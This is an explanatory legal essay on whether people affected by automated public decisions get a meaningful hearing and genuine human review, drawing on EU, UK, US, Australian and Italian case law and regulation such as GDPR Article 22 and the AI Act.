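# Meaningful human participation in automated administrative decisions, and the official who only signs

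## What a hearing is for, and two ways automation can make it a formality

An administrative decision is a public authority's binding decision about one person's rights, duties or benefits, such as a pension, a visa, a licence or a fine. Most legal systems give that person, known as the party, a right to be heard, which means they can learn the case against them and answer it before the authority decides against them. Authorities now do much of this work with software. Some programs calculate an entitlement and issue the decision with no official involved, while others give an official a score, a recommendation or a draft. The right to be heard usually remains in the statute, but how much it still protects the party depends on when in the procedure the outcome becomes fixed and on what the official who signs has looked at.

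In an invented case, a woman claims housing benefit, and the benefits office runs her bank statements through a program. The program flags a €1,800 deposit as income, which puts her over the limit. The office writes to her about the deposit and gives her two weeks to comment. She replies that her brother was repaying a loan and encloses a record of the transfer she made to him a year earlier. A clerk scans the letter into her file. Some days later an official opens a screen showing a proposed refusal and clicks to confirm it, and the office sends her a decision stating that her income exceeds the limit.

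Formally, she has had a warning, a chance to reply and a decision from a human being. But the file doesn't show whether the official could have taken the deposit out of the calculation, or whether the official read the letter.

### The stages of a procedure and who acts at each

The details differ between countries, but an ordinary procedure runs roughly like this.

| Stage | Who does what | In the benefit case |
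| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The authority tells the party that it has opened a procedure or is considering an adverse decision | The office writes about the deposit |
| Inquiry | Officials gather facts from the party, from registers and from other bodies | The program checks the bank statements |
| Hearing | The party answers, in writing or in person | The claimant sends her letter |
| Decision | An official with the legal power to do so applies the law to the facts | The official confirms the refusal |
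| Reasons | The authority writes down the facts and law on which it relied | "Income exceeds the limit" |
| Appeal | The party asks a higher authority, a tribunal or a court to look again | The claimant objects |

Authorities often divide these stages among several people, and did so long before they had computers. One example is the Irish asylum procedure described in *M. M. v Minister for Justice, Equality and Law Reform and Others* (2012), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The applicant filled in a questionnaire, and an official of the Refugee Applications Commissioner interviewed them. The Commissioner's office then wrote a report recommending for or against refugee status, and the applicant could appeal a negative recommendation to a tribunal. The Minister, who had not interviewed the applicant, took the final decision and could grant status even after a negative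 recommendation. Italian law responds to this division of roles by putting one named official (the *responsabile del procedimento*) in charge of the procedure, to run the inquiry and deal with the party.

Automation tends to shorten the middle of the sequence. Ramotti (2024), in *Participation in algorithmic administrative decision-making*, describes algorithmic procedures as condensed in space and time, and finds it difficult to locate any point in a fully automated inquiry at which the authority and the party could talk. But automation may improve the notice stage. Ramotti reports that some Italian scholars think data processing makes it cheaper to identify and notify everyone affected. Better notice helps the party only if the authority considers their reply at a later stage.

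### Why hear the party at all

Hearings are usually justified as a way to correct errors. According to a passage of EU case law reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the rule is meant to let the person correct a mistake or raise personal circumstances that bear on the decision. The person often knows things that are not in any register. For example, only the claimant and her brother know why he sent her €1,800.

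Her letter can correct two kinds of mistake. In *M. M.*, the CJEU split the assessment of an asylum claim into establishing the facts and assessing them under the law, and the same split works for a bank deposit. The claimant can say that the money was a loan repayment, a point of fact, and that a loan repayment is not income under the benefit rules, a point of law. An office applying a strict income limit has no discretion, meaning no choice between lawful outcomes, but it can still get the income wrong. This matters for automation because people sometimes assume that a hearing is pointless where the authority has no discretion.

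The other justification is that the authority owes the party an answer. It is about to use public power against someone who has given a reason why it should not, and treating her as a person with a stake in the matter means responding to that reason, even when the refusal is correct. The closest support in the EU judgments is a sentence in *M. M.*, where the CJEU derives the duty to give reasons from respect for the rights of the defence and requires the reasons to be specific enough for the person to understand why her application is being rejected. This support is fairly weak. The Court does not mention dignity, and the sentence can also be read as a way to correct errors, since a person who understands a refusal can find any mistake in it.

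The two justifications lead to different conclusions when the party could not have changed the result. Ramotti describes a related rule in Italian law, under which a court does not annul a decision for lack of notice if the administration proves that the decision's content could not have been different. On the error-correction view, that rule is sensible because the omission did not affect the party's result. But if the authority owed her an answer, it still wronged her. Suppose the benefit rules did count every deposit as income. The claimant's letter would then have no error to correct, but the office would still owe her a sentence explaining that repaid loans count too.

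### The rule in EU and American law

The best-known European text is Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, titled the right to good administration (European Union, 2016). It gives every person the right to be heard before any individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken, to have access to their file, and to be given reasons. It binds the EU's own institutions and bodies. The CJEU's *Khaled Boudjlida v Préfet des Pyrénées-Atlantiques* (2014) confirmed that an applicant for a national residence permit cannot rely on it, although *M. M.* had described it as being of general application. National authorities must also hear people when they act within the scope of EU law, because the right to be heard is part of the rights of the defence, a general principle of that law. A purely domestic benefit falls under national rules. Finland's constitution, for example, requires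 an Act of Parliament to provide for the right to be heard, a reasoned decision and an appeal.

The drafters took the wording of Article 41 from earlier judgments. Their official explanations, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *Right to good administration*, list the CJEU's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) among them. The university had imported a Japanese scanning electron microscope. Scientific instruments were exempt from duty unless someone in the Community made an equivalent. The customs office first let the microscope in free and later demanded DM 31,110 in duty, and the European Commission decided that a Philips instrument was equivalent. The Commission had consulted a group of experts, and it admitted to the Court that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information about the apparatus.

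The Court declared the decision invalid. Nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had taken advice from people who did. The university, which knew best what its research required, had no opportunity to address the group or comment on its recommendation. And the Commission's reasons merely repeated the wording of an earlier decision. No computer was involved, but an office that accepts every recommendation a program produces can work in the same way. The Commission had argued that its task was technically difficult, and the Court accepted that such a task calls for a wide power of appraisal. But it held that procedural guarantees matter even more where an authority has such a power, and that they include a duty to examine all the relevant aspects of the individual case carefully and impartially.

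*M. M.* adds an explicit duty of attention. Mr M., a Rwandan law graduate, was refused refugee status in Ireland and then applied for subsidiary protection, a status for people who are not refugees but face a real risk of serious harm at home. The Minister refused without hearing him again, relying largely on the earlier refusal. Ireland argued that the first hearing was enough because the two applications overlapped substantially. The CJEU held that he had a right to be heard in each procedure, and that authorities must "pay due attention to the observations" a person submits. However, the directive on refugee status did not oblige the Minister to send Mr M. the arguments for a planned refusal in advance, and an authority may still refuse an application after considering the person's observations properly.

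The EU judgments place the duty on the authority as a whole, while the American rule places it on a person. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order of the Secretary of Agriculture capping their rates. The governing statute required a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony, an Acting Secretary had listened to oral argument, and the Secretary had signed the order, which stated that he had carefully considered the entire record. The firms alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew about the case only from conversations with staff in the firms' absence.

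Chief Justice Hughes wrote that, if this was true, the firms had not had a hearing: "The one who decides must hear." It was no defence that the evidence might support the order. An official's findings carry weight in law because the same official is assumed to have gone through the evidence and reached a conclusion on it. The recital of careful consideration did not settle the matter either, because an authority could otherwise satisfy the statute "by mere assertion".

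Hearing, in this sense, includes reading. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed assistants to investigate, an examiner to take the evidence, competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, and the parties to argue in writing. But an officer who keeps the decision must personally consider and appraise the evidence. The department could perhaps have let the official who heard the argument also make the order, which would have raised only the question of whether the law permitted that delegation. The government had warned that the firms' position would paralyse administration, and had argued that courts should presume officials to be conscientious. Hughes conceded that the duty might be onerous but upheld it.

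*Morgan* is narrower than its most famous sentence suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting the words "full hearing" in one statute, and it expressly left the constitutional question undecided. It also distinguished this kind of rate-setting, which resembles a judicial proceeding, from ordinary executive action. The firms had so far only made allegations, so the Court sent the case back for fact-finding. When the case returned, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the rate order void because the full hearing had not been given. Neither decision requires whoever signs a benefit letter to have read the file.

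Still, the reasoning in *Morgan* carries over quite well. A program that sorts bank statements does roughly the work of the subordinates Hughes described. By that reasoning, using it is acceptable as long as the official who confirms the refusal also weighs the material, including the claimant's letter.

### What kind of system, and how much of the decision

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The benefits office might use one that counts any deposit above €500 as income unless it comes from the claimant's own savings account. A machine-learning system derives its output from patterns in past data. It might give each claim a fraud score based on how closely it resembles earlier claims that investigators found to be false. Ramotti explains that someone who knows the programming language can read the whole of a rule-based system. A machine-learning system has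 readable code too, but it also has a model, a large set of numerical parameters produced by training, which people cannot readily understand. A claimant who is told about the €500 rule can argue that it misdescribes her deposit. A fraud score may give her nothing definite to answer, and the official may be unable to explain it to her.

A fully automated decision takes effect without any person considering the individual case. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a 2026 comparison of national laws, Conticelli discusses a hypothetical based on a real Dutch case. A restaurant owner applies on a government platform for a bonus to offset pandemic losses. The platform displays a page saying that she is ineligible, gives no reason, and does not let her correct or resubmit the application. When she asks the responsible office, it tells her that the page was a formal denial. No one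 will find out whether she simply made a clerical mistake.

In decision support, the system gives its output to an official who is supposed to decide. In Conticelli's companion case, a local authority handling an application for a newspaper kiosk licence obtains an opinion from an AI program and then makes the decision itself. It is hard to tell from the formal description of the procedure how much the opinion influences the decision.

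Either kind of system, the €500 rule or the fraud score, can stop a payment by itself or generate a draft refusal. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* proposes sorting decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones, and asks how human supervision can be genuine rather than symbolic. The worry that supervision will be symbolic is partly about automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other available information, such as a letter explaining a deposit, contradicts it.

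### Two separate failures

One way a hearing can become a formality is that nothing the party says can change the result. The program may have no way to record that a deposit was a loan repayment. The official may lack the authority to change how the program classified it. Or the office may have made the refusal final before the party's letter arrived. Ferrari Zumbini observes that authorities increasingly exercise their discretion in advance, through the design of the algorithm. If an authority makes all its choices at the design stage, it has none left to make when a particular person writes in.

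The restaurant owner had no hearing at all, and Conticelli notes that a rejection with no reasons and no opportunity to be heard is likely to be open to review. The benefit claimant's complaint is harder to prove, because the office can point to its invitation and to her reply.

The other possible problem is a merely formal official, who signs the system's output without weighing it against what the party said. The screen may show the proposed refusal but not the party's letter. The official may have three hundred files to clear by Friday, or may glance at the letter and trust the program anyway.

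Either can happen without the other. Imagine an official who reads the claimant's letter twice, checks the old transfer and believes her, but can't change the deposit in the program. The official's care makes no difference to the result. Now imagine that the office's online form has a box for loan repayments. The claimant ticks it and attaches the transfer record, the program removes the deposit, and an official approves the benefit without looking at anything. Her explanation changed the result, though no official considered it. She is unlikely to complain, but an official will also sign the next claimant's decision without reading anything, and that claimant's explanation fits none of the boxes.

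The older cases fit the same scheme. The Secretary in *Morgan* could have set different rates, but the firms alleged that he had not looked at their case. *Technische Universität München* involved both problems. The importer could not put its case to the experts whose opinion always prevailed, and the Commission signed a decision with reasons copied from another one.

An authority that confuses the two problems will probably spend money on the wrong fix. If the program has no way to accept a claimant's explanation, giving the official another twenty minutes per file won't help her. A button that lets the official remove the deposit won't help either if nobody opens the letter.

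## Working out whether a person or the system decided

The benefits office in the invented case would probably describe its program as decision support, because an official clicked to confirm the refusal. If a person did make the decision, the claimant gets none of the extra protection that EU and UK data protection law gives people against fully automated decisions.

The main European test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. An authority may still automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and lays down suitable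 safeguards. Benefits offices, tax authorities and immigration departments will nearly always need such a law, because they don't usually decide by contract and someone who needs a benefit is in a poor position to refuse consent.

Someone applying the article to a file first finds the act that fixed the outcome and checks that it had legal or comparable effects. They then find out what any person did before it took effect. If no one did anything of substance, they look for the law that allowed the authority to automate the decision, and for the safeguards in that law.

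It is rarely hard to tell whether a public decision has a legal effect. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts refusing a benefit, visa or permit, determining a tax liability, and issuing a penalty as legal effects. Most disputes are about which act was the decision and what the person contributed to it.

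### What counts as a person's contribution

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller, meaning the body responsible for the data, can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a system's recommendation, adds other factors and then decides.

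Under the guidelines, controllers should also record how far and at what stage people are involved in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for risky processing. This assessment is a sensible first document to request when contesting a decision. An authority without a record of what its officials contribute will have trouble proving it later.

The AEPD turns the guidelines into a series of checks, most of which concern the workplace more than the individual file. In one example, a prison officer handles a parole application that includes an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. The officer can't alter the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's presence is no evidence that a person decided. Another check is whether the organisation limits how many outputs an official may dispute, or creates difficulties for those who do. The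 AEPD also calculates that an official who must review 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

The evidence for this step includes the official's formal powers, the number of cases per day and any targets, as well as the case notes. The guidelines don't bind courts, but courts have asked for much the same evidence.

### When the score is already the decision

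In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), which the CJEU decided on 7 December 2023, a bank had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers took the decisions, which would mean that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

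The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. It held that SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision if the recipient of the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused loan applicants with low scores.

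The Court was worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not have obtained a meaningful explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. The bank took the formal decision but generally didn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score, while SCHUFA knew but could say that it had not made any decision.

In an administrative case, the ruling means that the act to examine may come well before the official's signature. Suppose a tax authority sends the benefits office a fraud score and officials refuse nearly everyone above a certain value. The score may then be the decision, even though an official signs each refusal. The useful evidence would be how often the outcome follows the score, what the office instructs officials to do with it, and what other information they have. The Court set no minimum percentage, and "almost every" only described the finding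 in that case.

Austrian litigation has tested the same reasoning within a single authority. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) developed a system that used past labour market data to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, based on factors such as age, gender, education and health impairments. It sorted people into high, medium and low chance groups, which affected the support they could expect. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition later that year because advisers had the final say and could depart from the calculated result.

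On 21 December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that Article 22 could still apply even though an adviser formally made the final decision. The lower court had to establish how far the calculated value in fact determined how advisers classified people. If the value was decisive, calculating it was already an automated decision, and the service needed a legal basis that met the conditions in Article 22.

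The Austrian decision matters more for public bodies than *SCHUFA* does by itself, because the employment service both calculated the score and used it. An authority therefore can't avoid the ruling by keeping its scoring in-house. The court also treated whether a person or the system decided as a question of fact. Instructions telling advisers to think for themselves are relevant evidence, but they don't show what advisers do when they have forty appointments in a week.

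### Proving that the reviewer did something

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the proof of human involvement in a private-sector case. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software detected suspicious patterns. The company said that specialist staff in its risk team investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed a driver. The district court had accepted this account in 2021.

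The appeal court held that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and there was no evidence that anyone had spoken to the drivers in person before the company acted. The drivers were therefore subject to solely automated decisions.

The ruling is useful to a party because Uber failed to prove what happened inside its risk team, which the drivers could not have known. A description of Uber's procedure was not enough. A public authority in the same position would need evidence about the particular case, such as a note of what the official checked and why the party's explanation did not change the result. The lack of contact with the drivers does not mean that every decision needs a conversation. In the benefit case, the claimant's letter gave the official something to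 consider, and a short written answer to it would be better evidence than a second official's initials.

### The UK's definition and its criteria

The UK has put part of the European guidance into statute. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU) with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

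Falling within the definition now has lighter consequences. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes a shift from prohibition to safeguards. An authority no longer has to fit a significant automated decision into one of the old exceptions. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For these, the authority needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, a contract must also make the decision necessary, or a law must require or authorise it. This stricter rule would affect most disability benefits.

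For every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires the controller to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards are weaker than the right to be heard described earlier, because they concern decisions the authority has already taken.

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The draft requires a record of how the person was involved but does not specify the record's form. The right-hand column below contains suggestions for satisfying each criterion in the benefit case.

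| Criterion in the ICO's draft | Evidence in the benefit case |
| --- | --- |
| The person reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | Times in the log showing that the official opened the file before the office sent the refusal |
| The person is able to influence the outcome | A function that takes the €1,800 deposit out of the calculation |
| The person has discretion and authority to alter the decision | A written delegation, and past cases in which officials used it |
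| The person has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Training records, and an official who can explain why the program counted the deposit |
| The person takes into account the relevant data and factors | An access log for the claimant's letter and the transfer record, with a note on both |

The ICO's word "discretion" is better understood to mean that the official must be free to use their own judgment about the facts and the rule, and to correct the program when it is wrong. Under a strict income limit, the official has no discretion in the administrative lawyer's sense, so if the ICO meant the word that way, no official could ever be meaningfully involved in such a decision.

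The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone knows of the particular case. A person must review the decision before the authority applies it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful involvement, and the same would be true of a benefits office that looked at letters only on appeal. The final guidance may word any of this differently, so an authority should check the current text before relying on a criterion.

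According to the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If it applies a simple rule that a person has set, the person made the decision. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the others.

That is reasonable for payment cards, but the benefits office's €500 rule is less clear. The office could argue that its managers made the decision when they set the rule, so Articles 22A to 22D don't apply and the claimant has none of the four safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's own position that designing a system is not meaningful involvement. Classifying a particular woman's deposits and deducing that she is over the limit is probably an evaluation of her data, however simple the rule is. The draft doesn't say when a rule stops being simple. The office's argument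 looks weaker in EU law, because the CJEU read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA*.

The Secretary of State can also make regulations under Article 22D, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to exclude token review explicitly, or to make a fairly light review sufficient.

Section 80 contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An unused opportunity is enough, so the official who confirms three hundred refusals without opening a letter would pass this test but fail the one in Article 22A.

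### When no one decided at all

The absence of human thought gives the party more protection in Europe, but it left an Australian taxpayer with less in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed income tax and substantial interest on it. The tax office sent him a letter giving a payout figure of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He borrowed money and paid, but the office later told him that he still owed the interest. An officer had entered information into a template that generated the letter, and he gave evidence that he had made no decision to waive anything.

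Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like the outward expression, but no one had reached the conclusion it expressed. The tax office could therefore consider the interest afresh. The majority thought the facts unusual and did not expect the ruling to make tax letters generally unreliable.

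Justice Kerr dissented. He thought automated systems were making it ordinary for complex decisions to come about without human mental processes, and wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". In his view, whether a decision has been made should depend on the circumstances, including how the authority's conduct appears from outside. The office had set up the process that produced the letter and sent it in the Deputy Commissioner's name to someone who had good reason to rely on it.

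The dissent is more convincing as a rule for automated administration. Under the majority's test, an authority could disown a favourable letter by showing how little thought went into it, which the recipient cannot check in advance. Where a court may review only a "decision", the same reasoning might prevent someone from challenging an unfavourable letter. Australian legislation avoids the problem in some fields by treating a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder. *Pintarich*, where no such provision applied, shows why the first step with a file is to identify an act that the law recognises as a decision.

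### Whether someone could have intervened

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the system more than the individual decision. Providers, the firms or bodies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

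Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference from Article 22 by comparing a gate and a switch. A gate is a person who must act for the process to produce a result. If the benefits office can't send a refusal until an official clicks, the official is a gate, even if they click carelessly. A switch is a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself, such as a supervisor who can block a batch of refusals before the system sends them at midnight.

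Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only that a person approve the decision, while Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene effectively. They conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than a perfunctory approval under Article 22. This is a fair reading of the text alone, but it gives less weight to the regulators' guidelines and the Uber ruling, under which careless approval doesn't satisfy Article 22.

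An authority may comply with Article 14 of the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR, or the reverse. A trained supervisor who watches 10,000 benefit decisions a day, understands the program well and can halt it could be providing effective oversight of the system. But if no one has considered the claimant's deposit, the decision to refuse her claim is still solely automated and still needs a law that authorises it. In another authority, a conscientious official might decide every case personally, using a score from a system that doesn't indicate when it is unreliable. Her decisions may be outside Article 22, while the system's design falls short of Article 14.

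The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, as well as many uses in migration, asylum and law enforcement. A machine-learning fraud score that can stop housing benefit would probably count as high-risk. The Act probably would not cover the €500 rule, because its recitals exclude software that only executes rules defined by people.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. That date won't apply to every system. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for certain systems already in use. The Act as first adopted gave existing systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.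 A party contesting a decision today will generally have to rely on data protection law and administrative law.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the proposed paragraphs. They would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only on the three existing grounds. The contract ground would apply even if a person could have taken the decision.

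The practical effect on public authorities would be small. They would still normally need a law that authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The word "solely" would also stay, so the official's contribution would still matter. Removing the word "right" might influence how courts read the article, although the CJEU already treats it as a prohibition with exceptions.

The change may not survive in any case. It appeared to have been dropped from an early Council compromise, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can begin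 only after that. The present Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

### Does "solely" reward adding a nominal human?

Critics of Article 22 object that if the protection applies only when no person is involved, the easiest way to avoid it is to involve one. An authority without a law authorising automated refusals could hire a clerk to confirm them. The claimant would be no better off, and would lose the safeguards that such a law must contain.

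There is some evidence that organisations do place themselves outside the rules, though it doesn't show why. According to the ICO's impact assessment, many classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement. But these labels would be just as common if organisations had added reviewers who do nothing. The assessment also cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Both figures are self-reported, and Uber could have given the same answer.

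Regulators say that nominal human involvement doesn't count. This has been the position in the European guidelines since 2018, and the UK has made it part of the statutory definition. Under *SCHUFA*, if a clerk always follows the score, that may also show that the score was the decision. Italian administrative courts have reached a similar result through a different principle, non-exclusivity, which requires a human contribution capable of checking and overruling the algorithm.

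This is a good answer on the law, because an authority gains nothing from a fake reviewer if the facts come out. But the party will find those facts hard to establish, since the authority holds the logs, the instructions and the staffing figures, while the party has only a letter with an official's name on it. The Uber drivers needed an appeal court to establish that the review in their cases was symbolic, and someone disputing €1,800 is unlikely to go that far.

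Better enforcement would not fully answer the objection, because Article 22 either applies or it doesn't, while human involvement comes in degrees. An official might read each letter for forty seconds, understand the program fairly well and depart from it occasionally. If a court finds that involvement meaningful, the party loses all the protection that depends on Article 22, even though the program still determines most outcomes. The law could instead base duties on a system's influence, as the UK does for transparency. Central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect, whether or not an official makes the final choice. The ICO counted more than 100 systems on the register in November 2025.

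The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards reduces the temptation to have an official merely sign off automated decisions, but does not remove it. A British benefits office can now admit that it automates most refusals and still operate lawfully, as long as it informs each claimant, takes representations, provides a person to intervene and allows a challenge. If it instead pays a clerk to click through the refusals, it can claim that Article 22C requires none of this until someone proves that the clerk had no meaningful part in the decisions.

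## Making one official answerable for the procedure: the Italian rulings

To apply the tests in data protection law, a court has to reconstruct what a person contributed to a decision. Italian administrative law puts a named official in charge before anyone has decided anything, so the party knows whom to write to and who will have to answer for the file. Law 241/1990, the general statute on administrative procedure, created this role when files were on paper. The courts had to work out what remained of the role after the education ministry used software to assign teachers to schools across the country.

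### What Law 241/1990 requires

| Article | Rule | In the housing benefit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 8 | The authority tells the party that it has opened a procedure and names the official in charge | The letter about the €1,800 deposit carries an official's name |
| 10 | The party may see the file and submit written arguments and documents, and the authority must assess them if they are relevant | The office must assess the claimant's letter and transfer record |
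| 10-bis | Before refusing an application, the authority sends the applicant its grounds and allows ten days for a reply. If it still refuses, its reasons must deal with the reply | The refusal explains why a repaid loan counts as income |
| 6 | The official in charge checks the legal conditions, establishes the facts and can ask the party to correct or complete a statement. The official then takes the decision or passes the file to the person who does | The official can ask for proof of the loan |

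Article 10-bis has large gaps. It doesn't apply to competitions for public posts or to benefit claims that social-security bodies handle. The claimant would have its protection if her municipality ran the housing benefit, but not if the national social-security institute did. The excluded procedures receive huge numbers of applications, which makes them attractive to automate.

Article 6 covers the common arrangement in which the official in charge prepares the file and a superior decides. The superior may depart from the official's findings but must give reasons. This protects the inquiry from a superior who has never dealt with the party. If a program produces the findings, the same rule could do harm, because the superior would have to give reasons only for disagreeing with the program.

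### The 2015 hirings and the 2016 transfers

A school reform, Law 107/2015, allowed the ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts through an extraordinary national plan. According to the news site Blitz Quotidiano, about 71,000 applicants waited until midnight on 1 September 2015 for the software's results. Citing a newspaper, the site reported that the algorithm gave an applicant's stated preference priority over the score. A teacher who listed Bari first could therefore get a post there ahead of a better-qualified colleague who listed it second.

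The ministry filled the posts in phases. Phase B covered vacancies left over from the normal hiring round. Phase C, a few weeks later, covered extra posts meant to expand what schools offered. A group of upper-secondary teachers received offers in phase B for lower-secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. In phase C, lower-ranked colleagues got permanent posts in their chosen subject and home province.

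The order of the phases may explain much of this. The better-ranked teachers were assigned posts first, when perhaps few local posts were on offer, and the local posts then went to the teachers who were left. If so, the software may have correctly followed a mistaken specification. The teachers couldn't tell whether this had happened, and they complained that nobody had explained how the algorithm worked and that no official had assessed their individual situations.

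In 2016 the ministry ran a nationwide round of transfers under ministerial order 241, which has the same number as the statute on procedure. Software again made the assignments. It moved teachers hired in phase C far from home, although there were free posts in provinces they had ranked higher. The teachers' union Gilda asked to see the algorithm, and the ministry refused in September 2016. The union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, which in 2017 ordered the ministry to release the source code.

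After the disclosure, a local union coordinator quoted in Molise Tabloid complained that parts of the code were missing and that the programmers had used two different languages for different phases of the transfers. This is only one side's account, but the court was still describing the algorithm as unknown in September 2018.

### The official as master of the procedure

On 10 September 2018 the Lazio court ruled for the teachers in parallel judgments, nos. 9224 to 9230. It said there had been no real administrative activity, because the ministry had handed the whole assignment to an impersonal algorithm. In its view, the number of teachers and territories, however large, could not justify using a mechanism that could not assess individual cases. The court listed the articles of Law 241/1990 whose guarantees it thought an algorithm could never secure, including those on notice, participation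 and the official in charge. It also found that using the algorithm undermined the duty to give reasons, and therefore the constitutional right to a defence in court, because neither the teachers nor a judge could follow how the ministry had reached its result.

Ramotti reports that the court called the official in charge the *dominus*, or master, of the procedure. Software could assist the official but could not lead or take the official's place. TAR Lazio used the same reasoning in *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019), judgment no. 6606 of 27 May, which annulled teachers' transfers to areas they had not requested, or had requested only as a last resort.

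The Lazio court took the party's position seriously, but its reasoning goes too far. A national round of transfers compares every applicant with many others on scores and preferences, and an official doing this by hand would probably be slow and make many mistakes. Software can also secure some of these safeguards, for example by sending a notice with an official's name on it. The court's better point is that a teacher with unusual circumstances had nobody to explain them to.

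### The three principles

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, had already taken a different view in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), a judgment on the phase B hirings that lawyers cite as 2270/2019. The judges wanted to encourage authorities to let software make the final decision directly in repetitive procedures that use verifiable data and involve no discretion. This saves time and rules out negligence or bad faith by officials.

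They still found for the teachers. Nobody could understand how the software had distributed the posts, and that was enough to invalidate the procedure. The results also looked irrational and seemed to conflict with the order of preferences in the 2015 statute. In August 2017 the court had already ordered the ministry to reconsider these teachers' cases without relying on automation, and a regional office later gave them posts that suited them better. The judges took this as indirect confirmation of the complaint. It also lends some support to the Lazio court, since the outcome changed once people looked at the individual teachers, though they did so under a court order.

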